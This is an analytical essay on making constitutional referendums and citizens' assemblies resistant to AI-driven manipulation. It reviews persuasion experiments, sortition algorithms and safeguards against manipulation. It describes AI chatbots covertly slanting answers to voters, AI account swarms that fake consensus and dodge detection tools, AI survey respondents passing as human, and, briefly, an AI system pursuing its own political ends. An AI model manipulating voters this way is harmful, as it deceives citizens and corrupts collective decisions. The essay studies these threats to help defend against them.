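# Designing consent and ratification procedures that resist AI manipulation

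## What must a ratification procedure withstand?

Ratification is the formal act by which a people, or their delegates, approve a proposal and make it binding. The proposal is usually a draft constitution, but it can also be an amendment or a transfer of power. Drafting is a separate step, often done by different people. In 1787 a small group of mostly wealthy men wrote the United States Constitution behind closed doors in Philadelphia, then sent it to the states, where legislatures and specially formed conventions decided whether to accept it. *The Citizen as Founder* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount, 2008) ranks this ratification step among that constitution's most important innovations. France put its 1795 constitution to a popular vote, and a yes-or-no referendum on the finished text has since become the most common way for the public to take part in constitution-making.

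AI systems can now write political arguments, tailor them to each reader and converse with them for as long as they like, at very little cost per voter. Someone might therefore use these systems to manipulate voters into approving a lasting decision. Proposed safeguards include assemblies chosen by lottery, waiting periods, higher approval thresholds and independent electoral authorities. These safeguards address different threats, so comparing them requires some agreement about what counts as an attack.

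### Why approval counts, and when it stops counting

The usual argument for putting a constitution to a public vote is popular sovereignty. If the people are the source of political authority, a founding document needs their assent, and its drafters have no authority to adopt it alone. Drafters who know that their text must survive a public vote also write with that vote in mind, which is why Elkins and colleagues, borrowing from the political theorist Jon Elster, call ratification a "downstream" constraint. They found only limited support in the available evidence for the idea that the vote makes a constitution more legitimate or longer-lived.

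The political theorist Lenowitz has objected that voters know too little about a draft constitution for their approval to justify it. *Condorcet Jury Theorem and Popular Consent* (2021) replies that ill-informed individuals can still choose well together. The Condorcet jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking the correct option, the chance that the majority picks it approaches certainty as the electorate grows. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each voter's chance falls to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. A single persuader who talks to everybody also breaks the independence assumption, because the voters then make the same mistakes.

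The sovereignty argument fails more directly. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) restates the philosopher Bernard Williams's principle that a coercive power must not itself create people's acceptance of the justification for that power. Otherwise, *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* (Newey) explains, the acceptance may be merely a product of power, and the assent of a deluded or misinformed citizenry proves little. Aytac doubts that this principle fits the rest of Williams's theory, which tries to draw its norms from political practice itself, but a designer of referendums can use it without settling that question.

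However, it covers only an attacker whose own power the constitution would justify, not a foreign state that tricks a people into adopting one. The ethics of consent offers a broader ground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026), people commonly think that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, and medical ethicists widely hold that view about patients. Unlike a patient's consent, a referendum also binds everyone who voted no, and one deceived voter among millions rarely changes the outcome. The test for a vote is therefore whether manipulation changed the result.

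### Manipulation and honest persuasion

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) starts from the idea of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. A good argument does that too, so a definition also has to specify the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most theories by whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. For votes, a workable definition is influencing people by deceiving them, bypassing their judgment or controlling what they see, rather than by giving them reasons they can assess. This definition leaves out plain pressure such as nagging, mostly because a voter alone in a polling booth can ignore it.

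In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, the philosopher Christiano describes manipulation in a way that covers mass campaigns. For him, a manipulator knowingly relies on a flaw in someone's reasoning, without which that person would have decided differently. Starting a process aimed at a large population counts as manipulation even if the manipulator has no particular person in mind and expects it to work on only a fraction of that population.

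Suppose a government wants longer emergency powers and publicly argues that the current law lapses after thirty days, while the last flood took sixty to deal with. Anyone can look up the law, and the opposition can reply that parliament renewed the powers in an afternoon. This is honest persuasion, even if the government turns out to be wrong. Slovakia provides a clear case of manipulation. *AI and Democratic Citizenship* (Giovanola, 2026) recounts that two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, an AI-generated recording circulated of a fake conversation in which the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. The country was in its pre-election silence period, when rebuttal was hardest.

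Over an evening, a chatbot might give a voter two hundred facts in favour of the emergency powers, nearly all of them true and none helpful to the other side. The few false ones are ordinary deception, but the true ones are harder to judge. The closest analysis is Breakey's *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023), which describes a persuader who has a sincere belief and sound arguments but deliberately leaves out true information that the listener might count against the conclusion. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and thinks it wrongs the listener. A politician or salesperson who does the same usually escapes the charge, because the listener should expect an advocate. Lack of time is also an excuse, but it is weaker in long or repeated exchanges and unavailable to a chatbot, which is never short of time.

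On this reasoning, a chatbot that carries the Yes campaign's name is persuading voters, even if it is relentless, while the same chatbot presented as a neutral guide to the referendum is manipulating them. Because it is odd to ask whether a chatbot sincerely believes anything, the beliefs of whoever deploys it have to be used instead. The volume of messages is a less clear case. Christiano points out that most citizens have little time, money and energy for deciding political questions. A voter with one hour for the question may never reach the other side's case, although nobody hid it. At some volume, flooding voters with messages amounts to controlling what they see, but Breakey's conditions do not specify that volume.

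### Four points of attack

The obvious target is voters' beliefs about the proposal, which both deepfakes and personalized messages can change. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines an anti-immigration referendum in which a retiree sees a video about pensions and a young environmentalist sees one about overpopulation. Personalizing the messages may make them more effective, though how much more is an empirical question. It certainly makes them harder to rebut, because opponents never see most of them.

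An attacker can also leave those beliefs alone and manipulate voters' impression of what others think. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of coordinated groups of AI agents that infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. In Altman's scenario, the agents pose as concerned mothers, retired soldiers and unemployed factory workers, and argue in local dialect across thousands of forums. People who think nearly everyone has already decided may follow the crowd, or stop campaigning and stay home. It is unclear how close this threat is. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes such swarms as emerging rather than entrenched, and predicts that the most immediate threat will combine AI's scale with human cultural knowledge.

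Opinion polls would be the natural check on a fabricated consensus, but AI can answer online surveys too. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent whose answers pass as human. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) presents the work as proof that AI can rig public opinion polls. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the case and conflates distinct risks. The journal rejected their letter, and one of them works for Prolific, a firm that supplies survey participants, while another used to advise it. Neither position should be treated as settled, but one working AI respondent is enough to show that a coherent answer no longer proves a person gave it.

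A third target is the wording and timing of the question, which an attacker may not need AI to manipulate. In November 2024 Qatar held a constitutional referendum on abolishing elections to its legislature, the Shura Council. Altman reports that only a few weeks passed between the emir's announcement and the vote, and that 90.6% approved. Hungary's government also took only weeks to organise Voks 2025, a consultation on Ukraine's accession to the European Union. The consultation was officially non-binding, but the government used the result to support its veto position in Brussels. Wording matters as it does in medicine, where some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. A referendum question can be framed in the same way, or it can tie an unpopular clause to a popular one so that voters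 can't approve one without the other.

The last target is the procedure itself, which includes the voter roll, the count, the official summary of the proposal, and the people in charge of them. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues mention attackers who use AI to overwhelm electoral processes or unfairly disenfranchise voters. Safeguards add more targets, such as the briefing papers for a citizens' assembly, the people who enforce a waiting period, and the software that summarises public comments, which someone could deliberately make distort them.

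Attackers also have reason to target officials' decisions about manipulation. Romania annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election after evidence emerged of foreign interference through TikTok, involving coordinated fake accounts, bot networks and paid influencers. Once an authority can cancel a result on such grounds, someone who dislikes a genuine result has a reason to fake evidence of interference. Altman notes that even a technically free and fair vote could remain under lasting suspicion if the winner used a powerful persuasion system.

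### Who might attack

A government that wants more power can manipulate ratification most directly. It often drafts the proposal, chooses the date and appoints some of the officials, so it can target all four points at once. Foreign states mostly have to work from outside, by influencing people's beliefs and their impressions of what others think. Before Germany's federal election of February 2025, according to Giovanola, the "Storm-1516" operation set up more than a hundred fake German-language news websites, partly using AI.

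A company that runs a popular AI assistant could influence a ratification vote without creating fake accounts for investigators to find. If millions of people ask the assistant what an amendment would do, a slight slant in its answers reaches them all. Summerfield and colleagues argue that even weak, unintended biases could noticeably shift political beliefs when an assistant has so many users.

The fourth and most disputed possibility is an AI system pursuing its own ends. Giovanola argues that AI systems do not act by themselves and that identifiable people make the choices behind them. Schroeder and colleagues describe agents that coordinate autonomously but still serve someone with malicious aims. None of the votes above involved a system with aims of its own. Such a system would presumably use the same methods, but penalties would be less of a deterrent. Altman wants strict financial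 and legal penalties for whoever funds or deploys fake grassroots campaigns, which would have little effect if nobody ordered the campaign. Safeguards that make an attack fail therefore deserve more weight than those that punish it afterwards.

### Two ways to get the wrong result

A ratification procedure can make two kinds of error. A false approval passes a proposal that people would have rejected without manipulation, and a false rejection blocks one that they would have passed. Both errors depend on what people would have chosen, not on the proposal's merit, so voters who turn down an excellent constitution after an honest campaign have not produced a false rejection.

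Suppose a country votes on a proposal to extend its government's powers, and the proposal needs a simple majority of the votes cast. After an ordinary campaign with honest argument on both sides and no manipulation, 47% of voters would support it.

In percentage points, *s* is the Yes share without manipulation, *m* is the change that manipulation makes to it, and *t* is the threshold. A false approval happens when *s* is no higher than *t* but *s* + *m* is above it. Here *s* is 47 and *t* is 50, so any *m* above 3 is enough. Without manipulation, the proposal would lose by six points, 47 to 53, but the attacker needs to switch only slightly more than three voters in every hundred, because each switch adds a Yes and removes a No. The attacker can also discourage opponents from voting, without changing anyone's opinion. If more than 6 of every 53 No voters (about one in nine) stay at home,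 the proposal passes with its original 47 supporters.

Manipulation can also defeat a proposal that would have passed. A proposal with 53% honest support fails if manipulation takes three points from it, since a tie does not pass. The people running the vote see only *s* + *m* and have to guess *s*, so the protection has to be in the procedure before the vote and can't be left to an investigation afterward.

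### How to compare safeguards

Four questions apply to every safeguard:

1. Which of the four points of attack does it protect?
2. What would it cost an attacker to get round it?
3. What does it cost honest proposals, in delay, money or false rejections?
4. Who controls it?

Watermarks are an example of how to apply these questions. Altman proposes a law under which all AI-generated political content must carry a machine-readable mark, and platforms must show readers a label. This would help protect people's beliefs and, to some extent, their impression of what others think, by countering fake recordings and fake neighbours. It would not address a rushed date or a loaded question. The marks look easy to evade, since Altman concedes that emerging models can already erase or alter them almost without trace. The law would also burden honest campaigners a little, because a small group that used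 AI to translate a truthful leaflet would have to give it the same label as a forgery. The platforms that display the labels would largely control the system, and some of them belong to companies that also build the models.

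## How far can AI move a vote?

A proposal with 47% honest support passes a majority vote if manipulation adds more than three points to the Yes share. Whether AI can do this depends on how many voters it talks to and how many of them it persuades to switch to Yes. Since 2025, researchers have measured AI's persuasion fairly well, at least in surveys, but they know much less about how many voters it reaches.

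### What one conversation does

In most of the experiments, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI system that argues for it, and rate it again. A control group has no persuasive chat. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in points on that scale.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than a point.

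Model size explained only part of the difference in persuasiveness. Ten times more computing power for training went with about 1.6 extra points, while two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5. The researchers also had a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, draft at least twelve replies at each turn, and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. An attacker therefore doesn't need a leading company's best model or the company's permission.

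Those conversations weren't tied to any particular vote. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied four real votes: the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. In each election, participants talked to a chatbot that favoured one of the two main candidates. On a scale running from one candidate to the other, the groups given opposing chatbots ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States and about ten points apart in Canada and Poland.

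The Massachusetts experiment is the closest to a ratification vote, because people were judging a proposal rather than two famous politicians. It was small, with about 500 participants grouped by their initial support. Among those who started between 20 and 80 on the scale, about half talked to a Yes chatbot and half to a No chatbot, and the two groups finished 22.7 points apart. This gap combines the effects of both chatbots, so if they were equally persuasive, each moved people about 11 points. Among strong opponents, the Yes chatbot raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control chatbot, but this group had only 99 people and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 24. The No chatbot lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points.

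The most likely reason for these larger effects is that people had firmer views about Donald Trump than about psychedelics. Like the psychedelics measure, many constitutional amendments are technical and new to most voters. A vote on independence, which people may have argued about for decades, is probably more like the presidential election.

In the presidential experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed in the debriefing that it had been instructed to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which seems to conflict with that briefing. A partisan chatbot that people mistake for a neutral guide is manipulating them, so on the researchers' own description, the experiment came close to measuring manipulation directly.

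### AI against expert persuaders

Campaigns can already hire skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than they are. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy questions by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

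| Persuader | Persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted another eight hours. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people measured in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

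### Volume beats accuracy

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

They attribute this to the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion effects. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to help about as much as true ones. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims, since their sense that a partner had lied barely correlated with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

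When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model in the 19-model experiments to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than the cause of the persuasion. In the most persuasive configurations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average. Even if a perfect fact-checker removed all the inaccurate claims, voters could still hear a one-sided case built from the remaining 70%.

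The claim-count account has some experimental support beyond the speed limit. When Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two groups shrank from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the instruction that had worked best in the 19-model experiments, which was to argue with information, and found no overall gain. The instruction made Claude somewhat more persuasive and GPT-4.1 clearly less so. The 89% figure is also a correlation across 13 averages. The speed limit changed length and delay together, so nobody knows which mattered more. Persuasive models do tend to make many claims, but claim count is a shaky basis for predicting how persuasive a particular model will be.

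A legal limit on AI's speed would give a referendum only limited protection. It would remove AI's advantage over the best human debaters, but the slowed AI still moved people by nearly ten points, about as far as those debaters did after coaching. Unlike a debater, AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once. A company that runs a public chatbot might obey the limit, but someone running a small model on their own machines would have no reason to.

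### Getting people to act

Voting requires people to act, not just to rate an issue differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. A conversation with the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

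Across the conditions tested, a method's effect on attitudes was uncorrelated with its effect on petition signing. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still increased signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

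Donations followed a similar pattern. In the last of the expert-persuader experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

For a ratification vote, this suggests that an attacker would run two campaigns, one to persuade the undecided and one to get existing supporters to the polls. The turnout campaign would need a large effect to change the result by itself. Suppose 47% of eligible voters favor Yes, 53% favor No, and 60% of each side would normally vote. If nobody changes their mind, turnout among Yes supporters has to rise to about 68% for Yes to win. In the US presidential experiment, talking to a chatbot that argued for their own candidate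 raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by only about 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, partly because many had already answered 100. The larger effects on petition signing may not carry over to voting at a polling station, because signing a petition online takes only a minute.

### Fabricated consensus

Schroeder and colleagues warn that one operator could run thousands of coordinated AI accounts, which would fake a crowd instead of arguing with each voter. The accounts would map who talks to whom to find the communities worth joining. They would post at irregular hours to evade older detection tools, which look for accounts that behave too much alike. They would also try many versions of a message and spread the ones that get a response.

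A reader then sees the same opinion from a dozen apparently unconnected people and counts it as a dozen pieces of evidence, when it is one. This may get around the problem of reach, because nobody has to sit through a long conversation with a chatbot.

An adaptive AI swarm that shifts a real vote by faking a majority is still a projection, made by Schroeder and colleagues in mid-2025, but parts of this scenario have already happened. AI-generated deepfakes appeared in Taiwan's and India's 2024 campaigns, and fabricated news outlets now take part in debates on climate policy and foreign aid. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

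Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign gives some reason to doubt that AI-run fake accounts would move many votes. The Internet Research Agency ran its fake accounts by hand, with no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, and one percent of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this failure to human labour, blunt messages and slow revision, and expect language models to remove those limits. They may be right about the quality of the posts, but writing posts more easily doesn't by itself put them in front of the other 99% of users. The chatbot experiments can't settle whether AI-run accounts would do better, because they tested conversations with one persuader, not many accounts that appear to be different people.

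### The sceptics' case

Sceptics mostly accept the survey results but doubt that they carry over to a campaign. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In their experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen either. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of getting voters' attention. They still thought the threat was limited, because a campaign can buy more advertising far more easily than it can get more people to chat.

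Part of this evidence is out of date because the 2025 tests used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Using newer models, Chen and colleagues found in their 2026 benchmark that a conversation raised the share of people supporting in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. At the estimated $48 to $74 per person persuaded, moving three points in a referendum with ten million voters, or 300,000 people, would cost $14 million to $22 million. A foreign state could afford that, but it would have to find enough people willing to talk to the AI.

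Voters may be less willing to talk to a chatbot outside a study. The participants were paid survey-takers with little else to do during the survey. In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one of Nature's referees objected that people who agree to chat with a bot may be unusually open to new arguments. Two findings partly answer these concerns. In the 19-model experiments, people could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. Some of the effect was still detectable months later, which would be odd if people had only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Neither finding shows that a busy voter would start such a conversation.

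Another limitation of these experiments is that participants heard only one persuader, with no one arguing the other side. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that real campaigns are full of competing claims, and that people can ignore any of them. The Massachusetts result suggests that chatbots can persuade people in either direction, so two equally equipped campaigns might partly cancel each other out. This offers little protection if the government controls one side and has deprived the other of money or airtime.

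An advertisement moved opinion by 13.5 percentage points in the 2026 benchmark, but Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. The benchmark measured opinion on a single policy just after people watched the advertisement, which is different from measuring votes, but most of the effect seems to disappear between the survey and the ballot box. If the effect of chatbots shrank by the same proportion, their 20 points would become about one and a half, though nobody has shown that this happens. A live campaign experiment that compared turnout and votes between places with and without AI persuaders would be much better evidence than another survey.

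### From scale points to votes

Suppose the Yes campaign's chatbots reach 30% of the voters in the running example, and that the Yes share among those voters rises by a net 15 points, counting people who switch to Yes and subtracting any who switch to No. The change in the overall result is the reach multiplied by the conversion:

*m* = 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points

Support rises from 47% to 51.5% and the proposal passes. If the chatbots manipulated people, this is a false approval. Both inputs are illustrative. The 15 does not come from the 15.9-point maximum in the 19-model experiments, which is measured in scale points and can't be used in this formula.

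Suppose people vote Yes on a proposal when they rate it above 50 out of 100. If a chatbot moves each of a hundred voters from 20 to 35, the persuasion effect is 15 points, but no votes change. If it moves each of a hundred voters from 45 to 55, the effect is only 10 points, but all hundred votes switch. The result depends on how many people cross 50, which the average effect doesn't show. A referee of the Nature study made the same point about supporters who drift from 100 to 98, and asked how many people had really switched.

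Some experiments come closer to an answer. In the expert-persuader studies, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Even that isn't a net figure, because it leaves out supporters who moved the other way and people who would have changed their answer anyway. Stated votes and shares of supporters fit the formula better, and they give very different answers about how much of the electorate an attacker has to reach to gain three points:

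| Source of the conversion figure | Net conversion (percentage points) | Reach needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated vote, US election (Lin and colleagues) | 1 to 2 | Impossible, even at 100% |
| Stated vote, Canadian election (Lin and colleagues) | 5 to 7 | 42% to 60% |
| Illustrative figure | 15 | 20% |
| Share supporting a policy (Chen and colleagues, 2026) | 14 to 20 | 15% to 22% |

An unfamiliar amendment probably belongs nearer the bottom of the table than a presidential election, though all these figures come from surveys and should be discounted by some unknown amount. To reach 30% of an electorate of ten million, the attacker needs three million conversations. The median professional canvasser in the 2026 experiments had held about 10,000 in their whole career, so three million would take 300 such careers. AI can supply that labour, but the attacker still has to find enough people willing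 to listen, unless they run one of the general-purpose chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already talk to every week.

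## Are randomly selected assemblies harder to manipulate than the whole electorate?

Winning three extra percentage points in a large referendum means persuading hundreds of thousands of people. A citizens' assembly gives the question, or part of it, to a much smaller group, usually about 100 to 150 people chosen by lottery. They meet over several weekends to hear evidence, discuss it and make a recommendation or a decision. An attacker can't target the members before the draw because nobody knows who they will be. After the draw, though, the attacker has only about 150 people to influence instead of ten million.

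### How the lottery works

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly decline, so organisers use a longer procedure than drawing members straight from the population by lottery. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes this procedure, which begins with random invitations to thousands of people. In Germany, municipalities hold the address records, so organisers have to choose towns before they can choose people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) addresses this problem with data from Germany's assembly on nutrition.

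The pool of people who accept an invitation rarely resembles the country. College graduates, for example, accept more often than other people. Organisers correct for this by stratification, which means setting quotas for traits such as age, gender and education. A 40-person panel might need 19 to 21 women. An algorithm then draws a panel at random from the pool, subject to every quota.

Many different panels can meet the same quotas, so the selection algorithm strongly affects who gets in. Older algorithms added one person at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. In nine of the ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues examined, the older method they tested gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the smallest chance as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers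 for 110 seats, so an equal chance for everyone would have been 6.4%. The older method gave the unluckiest volunteer at most a 0.03% chance, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%.

### The case for a lottery

In *Here's what it might look like if A.I. is deployed to sway elections* (2023), the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagined "Clogger", an AI system that a campaign uses to change votes with whatever messages work. They recommended privacy protection, regulation and a ban on bots that pose as people, but didn't propose assemblies. Lessig's *Protected Democracy* (2025) calls for "protected democratic deliberation", something like a citizens' assembly, to safeguard democracy against AI.

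People used lotteries to guard against manipulation long before AI. According to Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, ancient Athens and the late medieval Italian republics used sortition (selection by lot) mainly to stop factions from capturing public offices, and cared less about whether those selected resembled the public. People selected by lot also have no campaign donors to repay and no re-election to worry about.

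The draw protects members only as long as nobody can predict it. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, an attacker who wanted to bribe members before the draw would have had to pay about 16 volunteers for each one who got a seat, and would first have needed the list of volunteers. LEXIMIN gives less protection than it appears to, because it draws from a fairly small set of panels, so some volunteers tend to be selected together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) offers an alternative that makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. Organisers could do this by redrawing the whole panel at random until it met the quotas, but that would take far too long. The paper's algorithm, MaxEntropy, produces the same result faster, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems.

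Once members are drawn, protection against manipulation has to come from how the assembly works. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* points out that members get paid time and extensive information, whereas busy voters may go with their gut, and suggests that this "perhaps" makes the process more robust to AI-augmented advertising and manipulation. Members do hear both sides, unlike the participants in most persuasion experiments, and meeting in person keeps out anything like Westwood's AI survey respondent. But the "perhaps" is fair, because members can still be exposed to manipulation on their phones in the evening.

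### Once the names are out

Suppose an assembly of 150 has the final say on the emergency-powers proposal, and 70 members would support it without being manipulated. A majority is 76, so an attacker who wants it to pass needs six more votes. In a referendum with ten million voters and the same share of support, the attacker would need more than 300,000 extra votes. Based on Chen and colleagues' estimate, winning those votes would cost at least $14 million, which is enough to bribe each of the six assembly members with more than $2 million.

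Bribing six strangers is risky, since any of them could go to the police, and a secret ballot prevents the briber from checking how they voted. Slower forms of influence are harder to detect. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* notes that someone could promise lottery-chosen legislators a good job afterwards, just as lobbyists can with elected ones. Long terms make this worse. A 2024 review of *Lottocracy* in the *Journal of Sortition* objects to a scheme with three-year terms at $100,000 a year, partly because members would spend so much time with well-paid experts and lobbyists that they would stop being a cross-section of the public. An assembly that meets for only a few weekends largely avoids that problem.

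An attacker could also change an assembly's decision by harassing members online until they quit. If a panel of 100 opposes a proposal by 53 to 47 and seven of the opponents quit, the proposal passes by 47 to 46. Organisers already struggle with ordinary dropouts. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) proposes a way to choose a panel that should still be representative after some members leave. Keeping members' names secret until the assembly has finished would help against harassment, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check who the members are.

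Members may also be influenced by the chatbots they already use. Between weekends, a member who didn't follow the session on constitutional courts may well ask an AI assistant to explain it. If one member comes back with a false claim, the others can challenge it, but if forty members asked the same slanted assistant, they will come back with the same claim and appear to confirm each other. The persuasion experiments tested people on their own, so they don't show whether group discussion would undo the effect or spread it. Banning chatbots for several weeks would be nearly impossible to enforce. A more realistic rule is to have members share what they learned at home with the assembly, where both sides can answer it.

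Manipulators would probably do better to target the people who run the assembly than its members. A slanted briefing paper reaches all 150 members at once, with the organisers' authority behind it, and nobody has to commit a crime as obvious as bribery. Bagg thinks this danger could outweigh the benefits of choosing legislators by lot, because legislation is open-ended, so inexperienced members would need long training, and whoever trained them would gain great influence. Shortening their terms would make them depend on the trainers even more. He compares the members to professional regulators, who often end up favouring an industry simply because they get their information from it.

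His alternative is to give randomly chosen citizens a narrow question with clear standards, like a jury's, which they can answer with little preparation. A Yes or No vote on one finished amendment fits that description fairly well, but a vote on a whole constitution fits it less well, because members have to work out how dozens of clauses interact and will need someone to explain it.

Readers of the blog Equality by Lot discussed a partial remedy under the post *Fung and Lessig*. Opposing sides would assemble the evidence and say which facts they agree on and which they dispute, and assembly members could call their own witnesses. Someone would still have to decide which groups count as a side. That decision carries much less power than writing the briefing, but the government shouldn't make it when the proposal is its own.

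### Lying to get a seat

An attacker may also try to put supporters on the panel. Random invitations make this difficult but don't prevent it. Suppose 1% of the population belongs to a well-organised movement, and the assembly's organisers invite 10,000 people at random, including about 100 members of the movement. If all of those members accept, but only one in twenty of the other people does, the pool has 100 members and 495 others, so the movement makes up about a sixth of the volunteers. Quotas for age or region won't correct this if the movement has supporters of every age in every region.

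Reserving seats by opinion might make an assembly more representative, but people can lie about their opinions. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, using numbers from a real assembly. A ten-seat panel on climate policy reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change, because they are 20% of the population. Of 100 volunteers, only four belong to that group. The other 96 compete for eight seats, so each has about an 8% chance of being selected. If one of them claims to be less concerned, five people compete for the two reserved seats, and the liar's chance rises to 40%. If the liar is selected, the less concerned group also loses one of its two seats.

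No algorithm can remove this incentive. Whenever the pool is skewed, filling the quotas means giving some groups better odds, and people can pretend to belong to those groups. Some algorithms make the problem much worse, including LEXIMIN, which prioritizes raising the lowest chances of selection. The quotas may exclude a large group of volunteers unless the panel also includes someone with a rare combination of traits. If one volunteer falsely claims that combination, LEXIMIN may guarantee the liar a seat in order to give the whole group a chance. Flanigan and colleagues proved that this can happen even with an arbitrarily large pool.

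The obvious fix is to keep the highest chance as low as possible, but that often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, look for a compromise they call Goldilocks. It chooses the odds that make this score as small as possible:

score = (highest chance ÷ average chance) + *γ* × (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

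The first part penalises very high chances, which reward liars, and the second penalises very low ones, which are unfair. *γ* weights the second part, and Baharav and Flanigan mostly set it to 1. With that weight and an average chance of 10%, a lottery whose chances run from 2% to 40% scores 4 + 5 = 9, while one whose chances run from 5% to 20% scores 2 + 2 = 4. In data from real assemblies, Goldilocks was nearly as fair as LEXIMIN and nearly as resistant to lying as the rule that minimises the highest chance.

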